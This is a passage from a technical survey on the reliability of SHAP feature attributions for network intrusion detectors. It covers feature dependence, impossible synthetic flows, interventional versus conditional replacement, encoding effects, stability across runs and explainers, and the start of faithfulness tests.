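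## What if features depend on one another, or the tested flow could not exist?

To compute a coalition's value, SHAP fills in the missing features from a background flow, regardless of the kept features' values. Many features of a flow record constrain one another, so the combined row can be one that no real traffic could produce.

Take an alert on a TCP flow with one SYN packet, a mean packet length of 900 bytes and a maximum of 1,500. The background flow is a DNS lookup over UDP, a protocol that has no SYN flag, and its packets average 80 bytes with a maximum of 100. Suppose the alert's features join in the order mean length, SYN count, protocol, maximum length:

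| After this feature joins | Protocol | SYN packets | Mean length | Maximum length | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | UDP | 0 | 80 | 100 | none |
| mean length | UDP | 0 | 900 | 100 | mean above maximum |
| SYN count | UDP | 1 | 900 | 100 | mean above maximum, TCP flag on UDP |
| protocol | TCP | 1 | 900 | 100 | mean above maximum |
| maximum length (the alert) | TCP | 1 | 900 | 1,500 | none |

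All three flows in between are impossible. In this order, the credit for the mean length is the second row's score minus the first row's, so it depends on how the detector scores a flow whose average packet is nine times as long as its longest packet.

Of the 16 coalitions of these four features, 7 are impossible flows, and 18 of the 24 joining orders produce at least one of them. The share of impossible flows grows quickly as more features depend on one another. With ten separate pairs of this kind, only $(3/4)^{10}$, about 6%, of the coalitions could exist, and only one joining order in 1,024 would avoid the impossible ones. A TCP background flow would remove the SYN problem, but the length problem would remain unless the background flow's longest packet had at least 900 bytes.

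KernelExplainer scores such mixtures directly. GradientExplainer moves along a straight line between two real flows. Each point on the line is a weighted average of the two, so it obeys any linear rule that both flows obey, such as that the mean can't exceed the maximum. But a point halfway along the line can be half TCP and half UDP. DeepExplainer runs the detector only on real flows, but its layer rules approximate the Shapley values that the mixtures define, so the meaning of those values is still in question.

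### Scores the detector never learned to give

Training fits a neural network's weights to real flows. The network will also score an impossible flow, such as a UDP flow with a SYN flag, but that score comes from weights fitted to other data and was never checked during training.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how badly this can distort explanations, using a test where they knew the right explanation. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, five features clustered around the opposite value. An isolation forest, which flags points that random splits separate easily, found every outlier, so a correct explanation had to rank the five deviating features highest. SHAP values computed from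 mixtures failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise and for two thirds when noise was highest. Explanations that used only realistic fillings failed far less often.

The mixtures caused the errors because replacing some features of a point near 1 on every feature with values from a point near 0 on every feature creates a new outlier, which the forest scored higher. Anomaly detectors that learn only benign traffic, such as the autoencoders in earlier sections, should have the same weakness. However, Frye and colleagues' comparison favoured realistic fillings because they had written the formula that generated the data and could draw the fillings from it exactly.

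### Two error rates that are always equal

Dependent features cause trouble even in the simplest detector. Suppose two error rates, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are always equal, and both are 1 in 25% of flows and 0 in the rest. Two detectors use them differently:

$$f_A = 0.1 + 0.8\,s_1, \qquad f_B = 0.1 + 0.4\,s_1 + 0.4\,s_2.$$

On real traffic, the two models always agree, scoring 0.9 when both rates are 1 and 0.1 when both are 0. With all real traffic as the background, the base value is 0.3 for each model, so the SHAP values for a flow with both rates at 1 sum to 0.6.

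The usual SHAP software ignores the kept values when it fills in the missing ones, a method called **interventional replacement** or marginal replacement. When only $s_1$ keeps its value, $s_2$ is 1 in 25% of the fillings and 0 in the rest. Detector A scores 0.9 either way, while detector B averages 0.6. When only $s_2$ keeps its value, A averages 0.3 and B again averages 0.6.

**Conditional replacement** replaces the removed values only with ones that occur together with the kept values. If $s_1$ is 1, then $s_2$ must be 1, so keeping either rate gives a score of 0.9 for both detectors. The rate added first is credited with the whole 0.6, and averaging over the two orders gives each rate 0.3.

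| | Interventional replacement ($s_1$, $s_2$) | Conditional replacement ($s_1$, $s_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Detector B | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Interventional replacement correctly shows that A does not use $s_2$, but only because it scores flows that never occur, in which one rate is 1 and the other is 0. Conditional replacement never scores such flows, so it cannot distinguish the detectors and gives $s_2$ half the credit even though A does not use it.

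Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) proved in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* that if $m$ features carry the same information, conditional replacement gives each of them $1/m$ of the credit, even if the model uses only one. The four SYN error rates that topped the CNN ranking of Ayan and colleagues carry nearly the same information. If errors account for 0.6 of an alert's score and that credit is split equally among the four rates, each gets 0.15, and a login flag with 0.2 ranks first.

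Interventional replacement splits the credit only if the detector relies on more than one copy, as B does. A neural network probably will, because in the first layer of a dense network or an LSTM, the weights from two identical inputs to the same neuron receive identical updates, so training does not favour either copy. A simple remedy is to add up the SHAP values of features that measure nearly the same thing. In the table above, the sum is 0.6 in every case. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, likewise propose explaining groups of dependent features together.

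Mohseni and colleagues also tried duplication on a detector of malicious Windows programs. When they gave 20 features an exact copy each, the originals' total credit fell by 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06, while accuracy did not change. This is close to the predicted 50%, but the trees were probably retrained with the copies, so some of the credit moved because the new trees really used them, as if detector A in the example had become something like detector B. Mohseni and colleagues describe the detector as fixed, but they attribute erratic results from a second model, XGBoost, to how it breaks ties between identical columns when choosing splits, which happens during training.

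### Which replacement is right?

Lundberg and Lee's theory starts from conditional replacement, and their software uses interventional replacement as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional replacement is the right definition. They distinguish the properties of a real object from the numbers that a program passes to a model. The mean and maximum lengths of a real flow constrain each other, but the detector receives them as two cells in an array, and a program can set either cell to any value. On their view, an explanation of the detector should describe how its output changes when the cells change. Changing the cells is an intervention in the causal sense, and it leaves the other inputs with their ordinary distribution. A feature that the detector ignores then always gets a SHAP value of zero.

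Janzing and colleagues feared that others would "improve" SHAP by estimating the conditional version more accurately, which is what Aas and colleagues had just done. They consider KernelSHAP's independence assumption a flaw that can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. One of their estimators weights each background flow by how closely it matches the kept features of the flow to explain:

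$$w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_S(x, b^{(k)})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $d_S$ is a distance over the features in the coalition and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. In the example with two error rates, background flows with $s_1=0$ would get almost no weight when $s_1=1$ is kept, so the fillings would nearly always have $s_2=1$.

Both sides report experiments in which their version is more accurate, but each measures accuracy against its own definition, so the experiments can't show which definition to use. Janzing and colleagues compare the values with $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, the coefficient of a linear model times the feature's difference from its mean, which is exactly what interventional replacement gives for a linear model. Aas and colleagues treat the exact conditional values as the truth.

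Frye and colleagues have a more substantial reason for preferring conditional replacement. If two detectors behave identically on all real traffic, they argue, an explanation that separates them describes behaviour nobody will observe. But their analysis also shows that as a classifier approaches the best possible one, its conditional SHAP values stop depending on how it works and reflect only how well each feature predicts the label. They confirmed this on survey data about drug use, where conditional values for one random forest matched the accuracy gained by retraining a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten features. Conditional values could therefore credit a shortcut feature in an intrusion dataset even if the detector had learned to do without it.

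The difference between the detectors would matter if a fault in the flow meter left $s_2$ stuck at 0. On an attack, A would still score 0.9, but B would drop to 0.5. This risk is visible in interventional values but not in conditional ones.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They first trained a model to predict loan defaults and set each applicant's features to the average, one at a time, in the order of their SHAP values. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional order, because some steps in the conditional order changed features that the model didn't use. They then simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking recovered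 more of the 40 genes. Interventional values did about as well when the model spread its weight over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

Interventional values suit an engineer who wants to know which inputs produced a false alarm, while conditional values suit a researcher who wants to know which features carry evidence of an attack. Conditional values can also show when a model's inputs stand in for a feature it was not given. Chen and colleagues trained a model of mortality without body mass index, which still had nonzero conditional values because it correlates with features the model used. The same calculation could show whether a detector trained without IP addresses still depends on them through ports.

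That credit depends on the data as well as the detector, and even its sign can change, as Mohseni and colleagues proved. Suppose a detector scores $0.1 + 0.8s$, where $s$ is 0 or 1, and ignores whether a flow goes to a web server. On a testbed, 25% of all flows have $s=1$, but 50% of web flows do, because the attacks target the web server. With these two features, conditional replacement gives "web flow" a SHAP value of

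$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \text{web}] - \mathbb{E}[f]\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.3) = +0.1.$$

On another network, with the same overall rate but errors in only 5% of web flows, the value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.14 - 0.3) = -0.08$. The same feature of the same flow now seems to count against an attack, though the detector has not changed and does not use that feature.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. With 20 features kept, few of 100 background flows will resemble the alert on all of them. Another approach trains a separate regression for each coalition to predict the detector's score from the kept features alone. At KernelExplainer's default for NSL-KDD, that would take 2,130 regressions. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids the retraining by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained to make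 predictions from a table of examples. TabPFN gave the best results in most of the paper's tests and was only slightly worse in the others, in a fraction of the time.

People may find SHAP explanations easier to read when they are computed from less realistic inputs. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts who compared several versions of SHAP gave the highest clarity ratings to the one that draws each missing feature separately. That version produces impossible inputs even more often than ordinary interventional replacement, which takes all the missing values from the same background flow.

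*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that papers state which kind of SHAP values they computed. Ayan and colleagues, for example, describe SHAP in terms of conditional expectations, but the KernelExplainer they used for the LSTM computes the interventional kind.

### Keeping the explainer to valid flows

An explainer can also keep interventional replacement and repair the flows that break known rules. El-Mahmoud and colleagues developed this approach for intrusion detectors. They define the rule-valid set $\mathcal{V}$ as all rows that satisfy every rule on a list, with four kinds of rules:

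- Domain rules limit single features or groups, so packet counts can't be negative and a protocol must be one of the allowed values.
- Order rules compare features, such as maximum ≥ mean ≥ minimum packet length.
- Gate rules depend on the protocol, so TCP-only flags must be zero outside TCP.
- Derived rules fix a feature that follows from others, such as a range that equals the maximum minus the minimum.

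Their theorem states that if an explainer queries a detector only inside $\mathcal{V}$, then any other detector that gives the same answers there gets the same explanation. "Answers" here means everything the explainer requests, which can include gradients and internal activations as well as scores. To prove this, suppose the explainer runs on both detectors with the same flow and the same random seed. The first query is then the same in both runs. It lies in $\mathcal{V}$, so the detectors give the same answers, and the next query is also the same. This repeats for every query, so the explanations are the same.

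Conversely, if an explainer makes a query outside $\mathcal{V}$ and the answer affects the result, two sets of answers can match on every valid query and still produce different explanations. Two actual detectors may not give such answers, but detectors A and B do if the rules include $s_1 = s_2$, because they agree on every valid flow and interventional replacement explains them differently. Someone can also exploit this gap by building a model that behaves normally on real data and misleads explainers.

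Identical explanations aren't necessarily informative. Suppose the repair enforces $s_1 = s_2$ by overwriting $s_2$ with $s_1$. Both detectors then get SHAP values of 0.6 for $s_1$ and 0 for $s_2$. If the repair overwrites $s_1$ instead, both get 0 for $s_1$ and 0.6 for $s_2$, even though A ignores $s_2$. The theorem holds in both cases, but the explanation depends on which cell the repair overwrites.

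A list of rules also catches only the violations that its writers anticipated. A flow with one packet and a duration of 60 seconds passes all the examples above, although a single packet has no duration. El-Mahmoud and colleagues test only whether a row obeys the rules, which they distinguish from whether it resembles the data and whether real packets could produce it.

The previous section reported how little SHAP's faithfulness changed for their feedforward, or dense, neural network when they switched to the protocol-aware version. The table adds the correlations for LIME and two tree ensembles, again averaged over the four datasets:

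| Model | SHAP, standard | SHAP, protocol-aware | LIME, standard | LIME, protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense neural network | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.28 | −0.07 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| XGBoost | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.18 |

The large changes were in LIME, which builds its explanations from random variations of the flow. Its correlation changed sign in 5 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, including all four for the neural network. In six combinations, standard LIME chose the same top features on every run. With valid flows, the average overlap between runs was 0.575. The new version changed both the sampling and the repair, so we can't tell from the study which of them mattered.

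SHAP's result for the dense neural network barely changed, but this does not show that impossible flows are harmless, because the network's explanations may never have involved a repaired flow. Only KernelSHAP repaired its mixtures. DeepSHAP and the SHAP method for trees received only the new benign background, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report which explainer they used for which model. This omission also makes the gain for XGBoost hard to interpret. The time per explanation rose from 0.1 milliseconds to about two seconds, which suggests that the explainer changed as well.

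The faithfulness score can also test flows that could not exist, because it replaces top-ranked features with their means. If the protocol has one column for TCP and one for UDP, their means might be 0.8 and 0.15, which matches no real protocol. El-Mahmoud and colleagues extend their theorem to such scores but leave counting the rule violations to future work, so it is unknown how often ordinary SHAP tests invalid flows on these four datasets. They also did not explain any CNN or LSTM. Repairing the mixtures would at least be possible for an LSTM, where KernelExplainer is often the practical choice.

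### How the features are encoded

SHAP values also depend on how researchers turn traffic properties into numbers. Hwang, Bell and colleagues studied this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), using US census data and a model that predicts income. When they grouped ages into ranges and retrained the model, age moved by as much as 20 places in the SHAP ranking for some people. Merging racial categories could bring the importance of race close to zero. Part of this is correct behaviour, since a model that sees only broad age ranges can learn less from age. But in one example they changed the age values given to the explainer without changing the model, and age still fell from first place to fifth.

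Intrusion datasets involve similar choices, such as Ayan and colleagues' integer codes for protocol, service and connection status. Common tools assign such codes alphabetically, so after scaling, ICMP would be 0, TCP 0.5 and UDP 1. A detector that treats TCP differently from the other two then has to learn a peak or dip in the middle of the scale. GradientExplainer's straight line from a UDP flow to an ICMP flow passes through the code for TCP, so the explanation can include the detector's response to a protocol that neither flow uses.

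The `service` column has about 70 codes. Numbering them alphabetically puts `ftp_data` next to `gopher`, a document-retrieval service, regardless of whether their traffic is similar. With another order, the same training procedure would probably produce a different detector with different SHAP values. Replacing one integer code with another always gives a real service, but that service may not match the flow's protocol. For example, a coalition that keeps TCP but takes its service from a DNS lookup can assign `domain_u`, which is DNS over UDP, to a TCP flow.

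The usual alternative, one-hot encoding, gives each value its own column of zeros and ones. This removes the false order but creates new impossible flows. For example, a detector with the score $0.5 + 0.2\,\text{tcp} - 0.2\,\text{udp}$ gives a TCP alert 0.7 and a UDP background flow 0.3. If SHAP keeps only the alert's `tcp` value and takes `udp` from the background, the flow is both TCP and UDP, and if it keeps only the alert's `udp` value, the flow is neither. Each column gets a SHAP value of 0.2, so a feature with a SHAP value of 0.3 ranks above both, although the protocol as a whole accounts for 0.4.

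Treating all the columns of one property as a single player solves both problems. The explainer then replaces the protocol as a whole, so no mixture combines parts of two protocols. *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) proves that columns grouped this way get the same Shapley value as the original categorical variable. Adding up the separate columns afterwards is easier and also gives 0.4 here, but in a more complex detector the sum can include scores for flows with two protocols or none.

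Encoding also affects how people read SHAP's summary plots, which colour each point by whether the feature's value is high or low. The colours are useful for an error rate, but for an integer-coded `service`, a high value only means that the name comes late in the alphabet. Ayan and colleagues' plots can show that `protocol_type` had a moderate influence on the denial-of-service score, but readers need the code table to tell from the colours which protocol raised it.

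## How stable are the attributions across runs, explainers and similar flows?

Two explanations of the same kind of alert can differ even when they use the same background data, replacement method and encoding. The explainer may sample randomly, or the explanations may come from different explainers, different training runs of the detector or slightly different flows. A stability test should vary one of these and hold the others fixed.

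| What changes | What stays fixed | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| The run | Detector, flow, background, explainer | Spread of each SHAP value over repeated runs |
| The explainer | Detector, flow | Top-k overlap, compared with chance |
| The trained detector | Data, design, accuracy | Share of feature pairs that swap order |
| The flow, slightly | Detector, explainer, predicted label | Top-k overlap and the size of the change in SHAP values |

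### Top-k overlap and rank correlation

Suppose an explainer runs twice on the same alert and returns these values:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `serror_rate` | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| `logged_in` | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| `count` | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| `src_bytes` | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| `duration` | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Top-$k$ overlap is the number of features that appear in both explanations' top $k$ by absolute SHAP value, divided by $k$. For $k=2$ the runs share only `serror_rate`, so the overlap is 1/2. For $k=3$ it is 1, although the order differs. Some studies use the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either list. For $k=2$ it is 1/3.

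Rank correlation compares the whole order. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{M(M^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Four features move by one place here, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. Kendall's $\tau$ counts pairs instead. Two of the ten pairs swap order, which gives $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$.

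Top-$k$ overlap and rank correlation can both be misleading. Two random lists of $k$ features out of $M$ have an average overlap of $k/M$, so an overlap of 0.5 is no better than chance for the top 5 of 10 features but well above chance for the top 5 of 80. Rank correlation gives a swap between 40th and 41st place as much weight as one between first and second. It also works poorly with KernelExplainer's default setting, which leaves 31 of the 41 NSL-KDD features tied at zero.

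### Repeated runs of one explainer

KernelExplainer's values vary between runs because it samples coalitions. According to *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023), it includes every coalition of a given size while its budget allows, then draws the rest at random. For one NSL-KDD flow, 408 of the default 2,130 coalitions are random. For a window of 20 flows with 76 features, the default budget fully covers only the 3,040 coalitions that keep or replace a single cell, and the other 2,048 are random. Explanations of windows are therefore likely to vary more than explanations of single flows.

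Keeping only the ten strongest features can amplify this noise. If two features are nearly tied for tenth place, the random draws determine which one gets a value and which gets zero. In an example from *Shaping Up SHAP*, three runs with identical settings on one record of dry-bean measurements did not all select the same four features.

Sampling more coalitions makes KernelSHAP attributions more stable. In a test on one census income prediction, *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that the estimation error was mostly variance rather than bias. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of coalitions, so using four times as many halves the typical error. Drawing coalitions in complementary pairs, where each coalition keeps the features the other replaces, also reduced the error.

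Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran the same estimator on the same model and input and found that the attributions differed substantially between runs. This happened across several datasets and models, even for confident predictions. Improved sampling did not remove the changes in feature rank. Summarising the background data as a few cluster centres made the runs more alike, but the resulting values could differ from those for the full background. This difference is separate from the noise of sampling a new background, because it comes from replacing the full background with a summary of it.

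DeepExplainer with a fixed background makes no random draws, so it returns the same values on every run, apart from rounding. TreeExplainer, the SHAP library's method for decision trees, is also deterministic. *The best way to select features?* (2020) defines an instability index from the variance of feature ranks over repeated runs, and the index is always zero for TreeExplainer on a fixed random forest. GradientExplainer's values vary between runs because it samples at random.

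An explainer can return the same attributions on every run and still be wrong. In the earlier ReLU example, DeepExplainer would return the same inaccurate values each time. The unfinished LSTM patch that returned only zeros would get a perfect score on any test of repeated runs. Fixing KernelExplainer's random seed makes its output repeatable, but only by hiding the noise that runs with different seeds would reveal.

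### Different explainers on one detector

In *Agree to disagree*, an early broad comparison on flow records, Dietz, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained five models: a decision tree, a random forest, LightGBM, a single-layer perceptron and a multilayer perceptron. They applied six explainers (SHAP, LIME, Tree Interpreter, saliency maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT). Some explainers work only with certain models, which left 18 model-explainer pairs. They used data from CIDDS-001, one day of CIC-IDS2017 and Edge-IIoTset, a collection of traffic from smart and industrial devices. They reduced each dataset to ten features, without addresses or ports, and explained 1,000 test flows from each.

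They also worked out what chance would produce. Two random top-five lists drawn from ten features share $5 \times 5/10 = 2.5$ features on average. A stricter score counts how many features match in order from the top until the first mismatch, and its expected value for random lists is

$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{10\cdot 9} + \frac{1}{10\cdot 9\cdot 8} + \dots \approx 0.113.$$

Most pairs of combinations shared at least 2.5 of their top five features, but many disagreed on the top feature, and many had an ordered score below 0.113. On CIDDS-001, SHAP, LIME and Tree Interpreter formed one group and the gradient-based methods another. Even the signs of the attributions often matched between the groups less than the 33% expected from guessing. For one randomly chosen flow, 11 of the 18 combinations ranked the SYN flag first. LIME gave the RST flag a positive influence for the multilayer perceptron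 and the strongest negative influence for LightGBM.

Some of these scores compare different detectors as well as different explainers. SHAP on a decision tree and LIME on a perceptron, for example, may disagree because the two detectors really rely on different features. The comparison of SHAP with DeepLIFT on the same perceptron avoids this problem. Dietz and colleagues computed SHAP values for the neural networks with DeepExplainer, which builds on DeepLIFT, so the two methods differ mainly in their reference flows, and these probably explain much of the disagreement. The study included no CNN or LSTM, so its scores can't be taken as estimates for those detectors.

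### When disagreement is harmless

Some explanations disagree only because several features carry the same information. On CIC-IDS2017, most explainers ranked packet sizes highly, but some put the mean first, others the maximum, and others the sizes in one direction. An analyst would investigate packet size in each case. In the global rankings for CIDDS-001, SHAP put the UDP column first for the multilayer perceptron, and DeepLIFT put the TCP column first. Most flows use one protocol or the other, so both rankings point to the protocol.

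Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, found that an XGBoost detector's built-in importance scores on CICIoT2023 were heavily concentrated on a feature called `Number`. Retraining the detector without `Number` lowered its F1 score by only 0.00002, because other features could take its place. `Number` has a median of 10 for benign traffic and 100 for attacks. Such round values look more like a recording setting than traffic behaviour, so the substitutes may be shortcut features too.

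Disagreement between explanations matters when it would lead the analyst to investigate different things, for example when one explanation ranks failed connections first and another ranks a missing login first. Adding up the SHAP values of near-duplicate features, as in the previous section, helps to distinguish such cases from harmless disagreement. If two explanations of an NSL-KDD alert rank different SYN error rates first but give the four rates a similar total, the disagreement is harmless.

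Correlation alone doesn't make features interchangeable, though. *I Choose You* (Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two highly correlated inputs and a target equal to their sum. A linear regression with both inputs had a mean squared error of zero. With only one input, the error was 0.53 or 69.8, depending on which one it kept.

One study compared six feature selection methods, mainly to test whether removing redundant features before training makes SHAP and LIME agree more. On artificial data with exact duplicates, grouping correlated features and keeping one from each group worked best. When the extra features were pure noise, this method did clearly worse than the others because it kept some of the noise.

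Across CIC-IDS2017, CIDDS-001 and Edge-IIoTset, selecting features often raised agreement a little, but the best method varied with the dataset and the detector. For a two-layer perceptron on CIC-IDS2017, the method that raised agreement the most also reduced performance by roughly 5%. On Edge-IIoTset, agreement was already high and selection sometimes lowered it. Dietz and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus more on models that people can interpret directly.

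### Retrained detectors of equal accuracy

Neural networks start from random weights, so training the same design on the same data again gives a different detector. For example, the two error rates from the previous section, $s_1$ and $s_2$, are always equal, so one training run may produce a detector that uses only $s_1$ and the next one that uses only $s_2$. The two detectors have the same accuracy on real traffic, but interventional SHAP values rank $s_1$ first for one and $s_2$ first for the other.

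*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) generalises this problem. When features are collinear (they largely duplicate one another), no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the example, a ranking that matches each detector changes after retraining, so it is not stable. A ranking that always puts $s_1$ first is wrong about the second detector, so it is not faithful. Declaring a tie avoids both problems but leaves the pair unordered, so the ranking is incomplete.

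The effect can be much larger than the explainer's own noise. *The Attribution Impossibility* compared the order of 435 feature pairs, the number that 30 features produce:

| Source of variation | Unstable pairs |
|---|---|
| 20 retrained multilayer perceptrons | 380 (87%) |
| KernelSHAP noise, 50 background samples | 47 (11%) |
| KernelSHAP noise, 200 background samples | 18 (4%) |

Rerunning KernelExplainer on a single detector therefore shows only a small part of the uncertainty. The rest matters for general claims, such as that LSTMs use login features to detect floods, but not for explaining why one detector raised a particular alert.

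Global rankings on intrusion data can be steadier. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compared SHAP rankings across five cross-validation folds. The Spearman correlation was 0.94 on NSL-KDD, 0.91 on CIC-IDS2017 and 0.84 on UNSW-NB15. Kendall's $\tau$ was between 0.70 and 0.83, so roughly 9% to 15% of feature pairs swapped order between two folds. Among the 7 to 12 entropy features designed for the study, the Spearman correlation was only 0.57 to 0.66, partly because similar features traded places.

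These correlations are high partly because a global ranking averages over many flows, and because any two detectors in a five-fold cross-validation share three quarters of their training data. There seem to be no comparable figures for CNN or LSTM intrusion detectors retrained from different random starts. Ayan and colleagues' CNN and LSTM had different top features, but a second training run of either might have changed its ranking. Training each detector ten times and counting how often each feature reaches the top ten would show which features consistently rank highly.

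### Small changes to the flow

If a flow changes slightly and the detector's output hardly moves, the explanation shouldn't change much either. Tolay tested this with 50 benign and 50 attack flows from CICIoT2023, adding random noise to nine continuous features such as packet rate, average packet size and the gap between packets. Tolay scaled the noise to 1% of each feature's interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of its values) and included only changed flows that kept their label and whose attack score moved by at most 0.05.

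| Detector | Mean Jaccard index, top 5 | Mean Spearman correlation | Mean relative change in SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| XGBoost | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.19 |

The median Jaccard index for XGBoost was 0.67, so four of the top five features stayed the same. The SHAP values of attack flows changed more than those of benign flows in all three detectors. For the random forest, the relative change was 0.14 for attacks and 0.05 for benign traffic. Doubling the noise lowered the overlap slightly, to 0.86 for the random forest and 0.75 for XGBoost.

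These numbers don't apply to a CNN or LSTM. A decision tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold and then jumps, whereas a neural network's output usually changes a little whenever an input does. Tolay also used TreeSHAP, which has no sampling noise. The same test can be used on a CNN or LSTM, but with KernelExplainer the analyst also has to run the explainer several times on the unchanged flow to measure how much of the difference is sampling noise. The changes to the flow should also respect the rules among features. Tolay's changes don't guarantee this, since they alter the minimum, mean and maximum packet size separately, and Tolay acknowledges that they don't generate realistic traffic.

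Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, studied an LSTM and a GRU on real sequences, windows of five consecutive flows from the TON_IoT dataset. Both detectors reached 96% accuracy. For 100 windows, the study compared the SHAP values before and after small changes chosen to mislead the detector. It measured the top-k overlap and a drift score,

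$$D(x) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\big|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')\big|,$$

where $x'$ is the changed window and $F$ the number of inputs. Most overlaps were between 0 and 0.4, and the GRU's were slightly lower than the LSTM's. Where the label changed, a new explanation is appropriate. However, the drift scores of windows that kept their label overlapped with those of windows that lost it, so the explanations also moved when the decision did not.

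Sampling noise may account for much of the low overlap. Maseno and colleagues gave KernelExplainer only 100 coalitions per window. If each flow has 40 features, a window has 200 cells, and 100 coalitions can't determine 200 values. They don't report repeating a run on an unchanged window, so the low overlaps can't be attributed to the changes in the traffic. In their test of 2,000 windows with GradientExplainer, a rule based on drift and overlap still detected manipulated inputs better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.70 for the LSTM and 0.73 for the GRU (0.5 is chance).

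Munilla and Khammas (2026), in *Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained a CNN, an LSTM, a feedforward neural network and a random forest on three datasets of device traffic. Their LSTM reads a flow record one feature at a time, so its sequence follows column order rather than time. For 100 flows per dataset, they compared the top ten features before and after a small change that usually flipped the label. They ran KernelExplainer with a background of ten cluster centres, and LIME for comparison. The chance column below is ten divided by the number of features.

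| Dataset | Features | Overlap by chance | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoT | 63 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| N-BaIoT | 115 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| BoT-IoT | 19 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

SHAP's overlap of 0.45 on BoT-IoT is lower than would be expected from two random lists, while its overlap of 0.32 on N-BaIoT is more than three times the chance level. LIME was more stable than SHAP on all three datasets. LIME's results for Edge-IIoT and BoT-IoT are identical, including the confidence intervals, which may be a copying error. Munilla and Khammas give one figure per dataset rather than per detector, so it is unclear whether explanations of the CNN or the LSTM are more stable.

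Another test added a feature unrelated to the label before training. After the small changes, LIME ranked this feature prominently on all three datasets, even though its top ten was steadier than SHAP's. The feature affected SHAP's rankings less.

Flows from the same attack can also have quite different explanations. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025) found that SHAP values varied widely within each attack class, more for SYN floods than for scans. A logic-based explainer called VoTE-XAI selected nearly the same features each time. The comparison favours VoTE-XAI, because a list of features can stay the same while their influence varies, and flows with different feature values should get different SHAP values. However, SHAP consistently gave a sequence number the highest average value across attack types. Sequence numbers are poor indicators of hostile traffic, so SHAP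 may be consistently identifying a shortcut that the detector learned.

### The cost of explaining every flow

Testing stability requires computing more explanations, and explanations take much longer to compute than predictions. Tolay timed TreeSHAP on 5,000 flows. It took 1.5 seconds for XGBoost, 5.6 seconds for the decision tree and 701 seconds for the random forest. The random forest had classified the same flows in 0.02 seconds. These times apply only to TreeSHAP. For a CNN or LSTM, the time depends mainly on the explainer, as the section on computing SHAP values described.

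Explaining only some flows saves time. On a test set with equal numbers of benign and attack flows, Tolay found that explaining only the alerts cut the work by about half. But it left every missed attack unexplained, since the detector had labelled those flows benign. Also explaining flows with uncertain attack scores, between 0.4 and 0.6, covered few of the missed attacks, because many had much lower scores.

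Tolay therefore also explained benign-labelled flows whose attack score exceeded a threshold between 0.005 and 0.011, depending on the detector. Tolay set the thresholds on validation data, aiming to cover 95% of missed attacks. Skipping the remaining flows saved 15% to 23% of the work on the balanced test set but only 1.7% to 2.6% on the full one, where about 95% of the flows are attacks. Nearly all the savings came from benign flows, of which the rule skipped roughly a third to a half. On a network with almost entirely benign traffic similar to the dataset's, the savings would approach a third to a half of the work.

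The selection rule needs only the detector's score, so it would also work for a CNN or LSTM. But skipping half the flows would not make KernelExplainer fast enough. Each explanation takes 213,000 detector runs, so at a million runs per second, explaining 500,000 of a day's million flows would take about 30 hours.

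## Do the highest-ranked features really drive the detector's output?

Even a stable explanation can misrepresent the detector. To test faithfulness, researchers change some features or retrain the detector without them, then check whether its output changes as expected from the SHAP values. Both kinds of test require design choices, and published comparisons of explainers conflict largely because researchers made different ones.

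### Five tests and their weaknesses

The most direct test removes the top-ranked features and watches the score. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, call the score that remains the descriptive accuracy:

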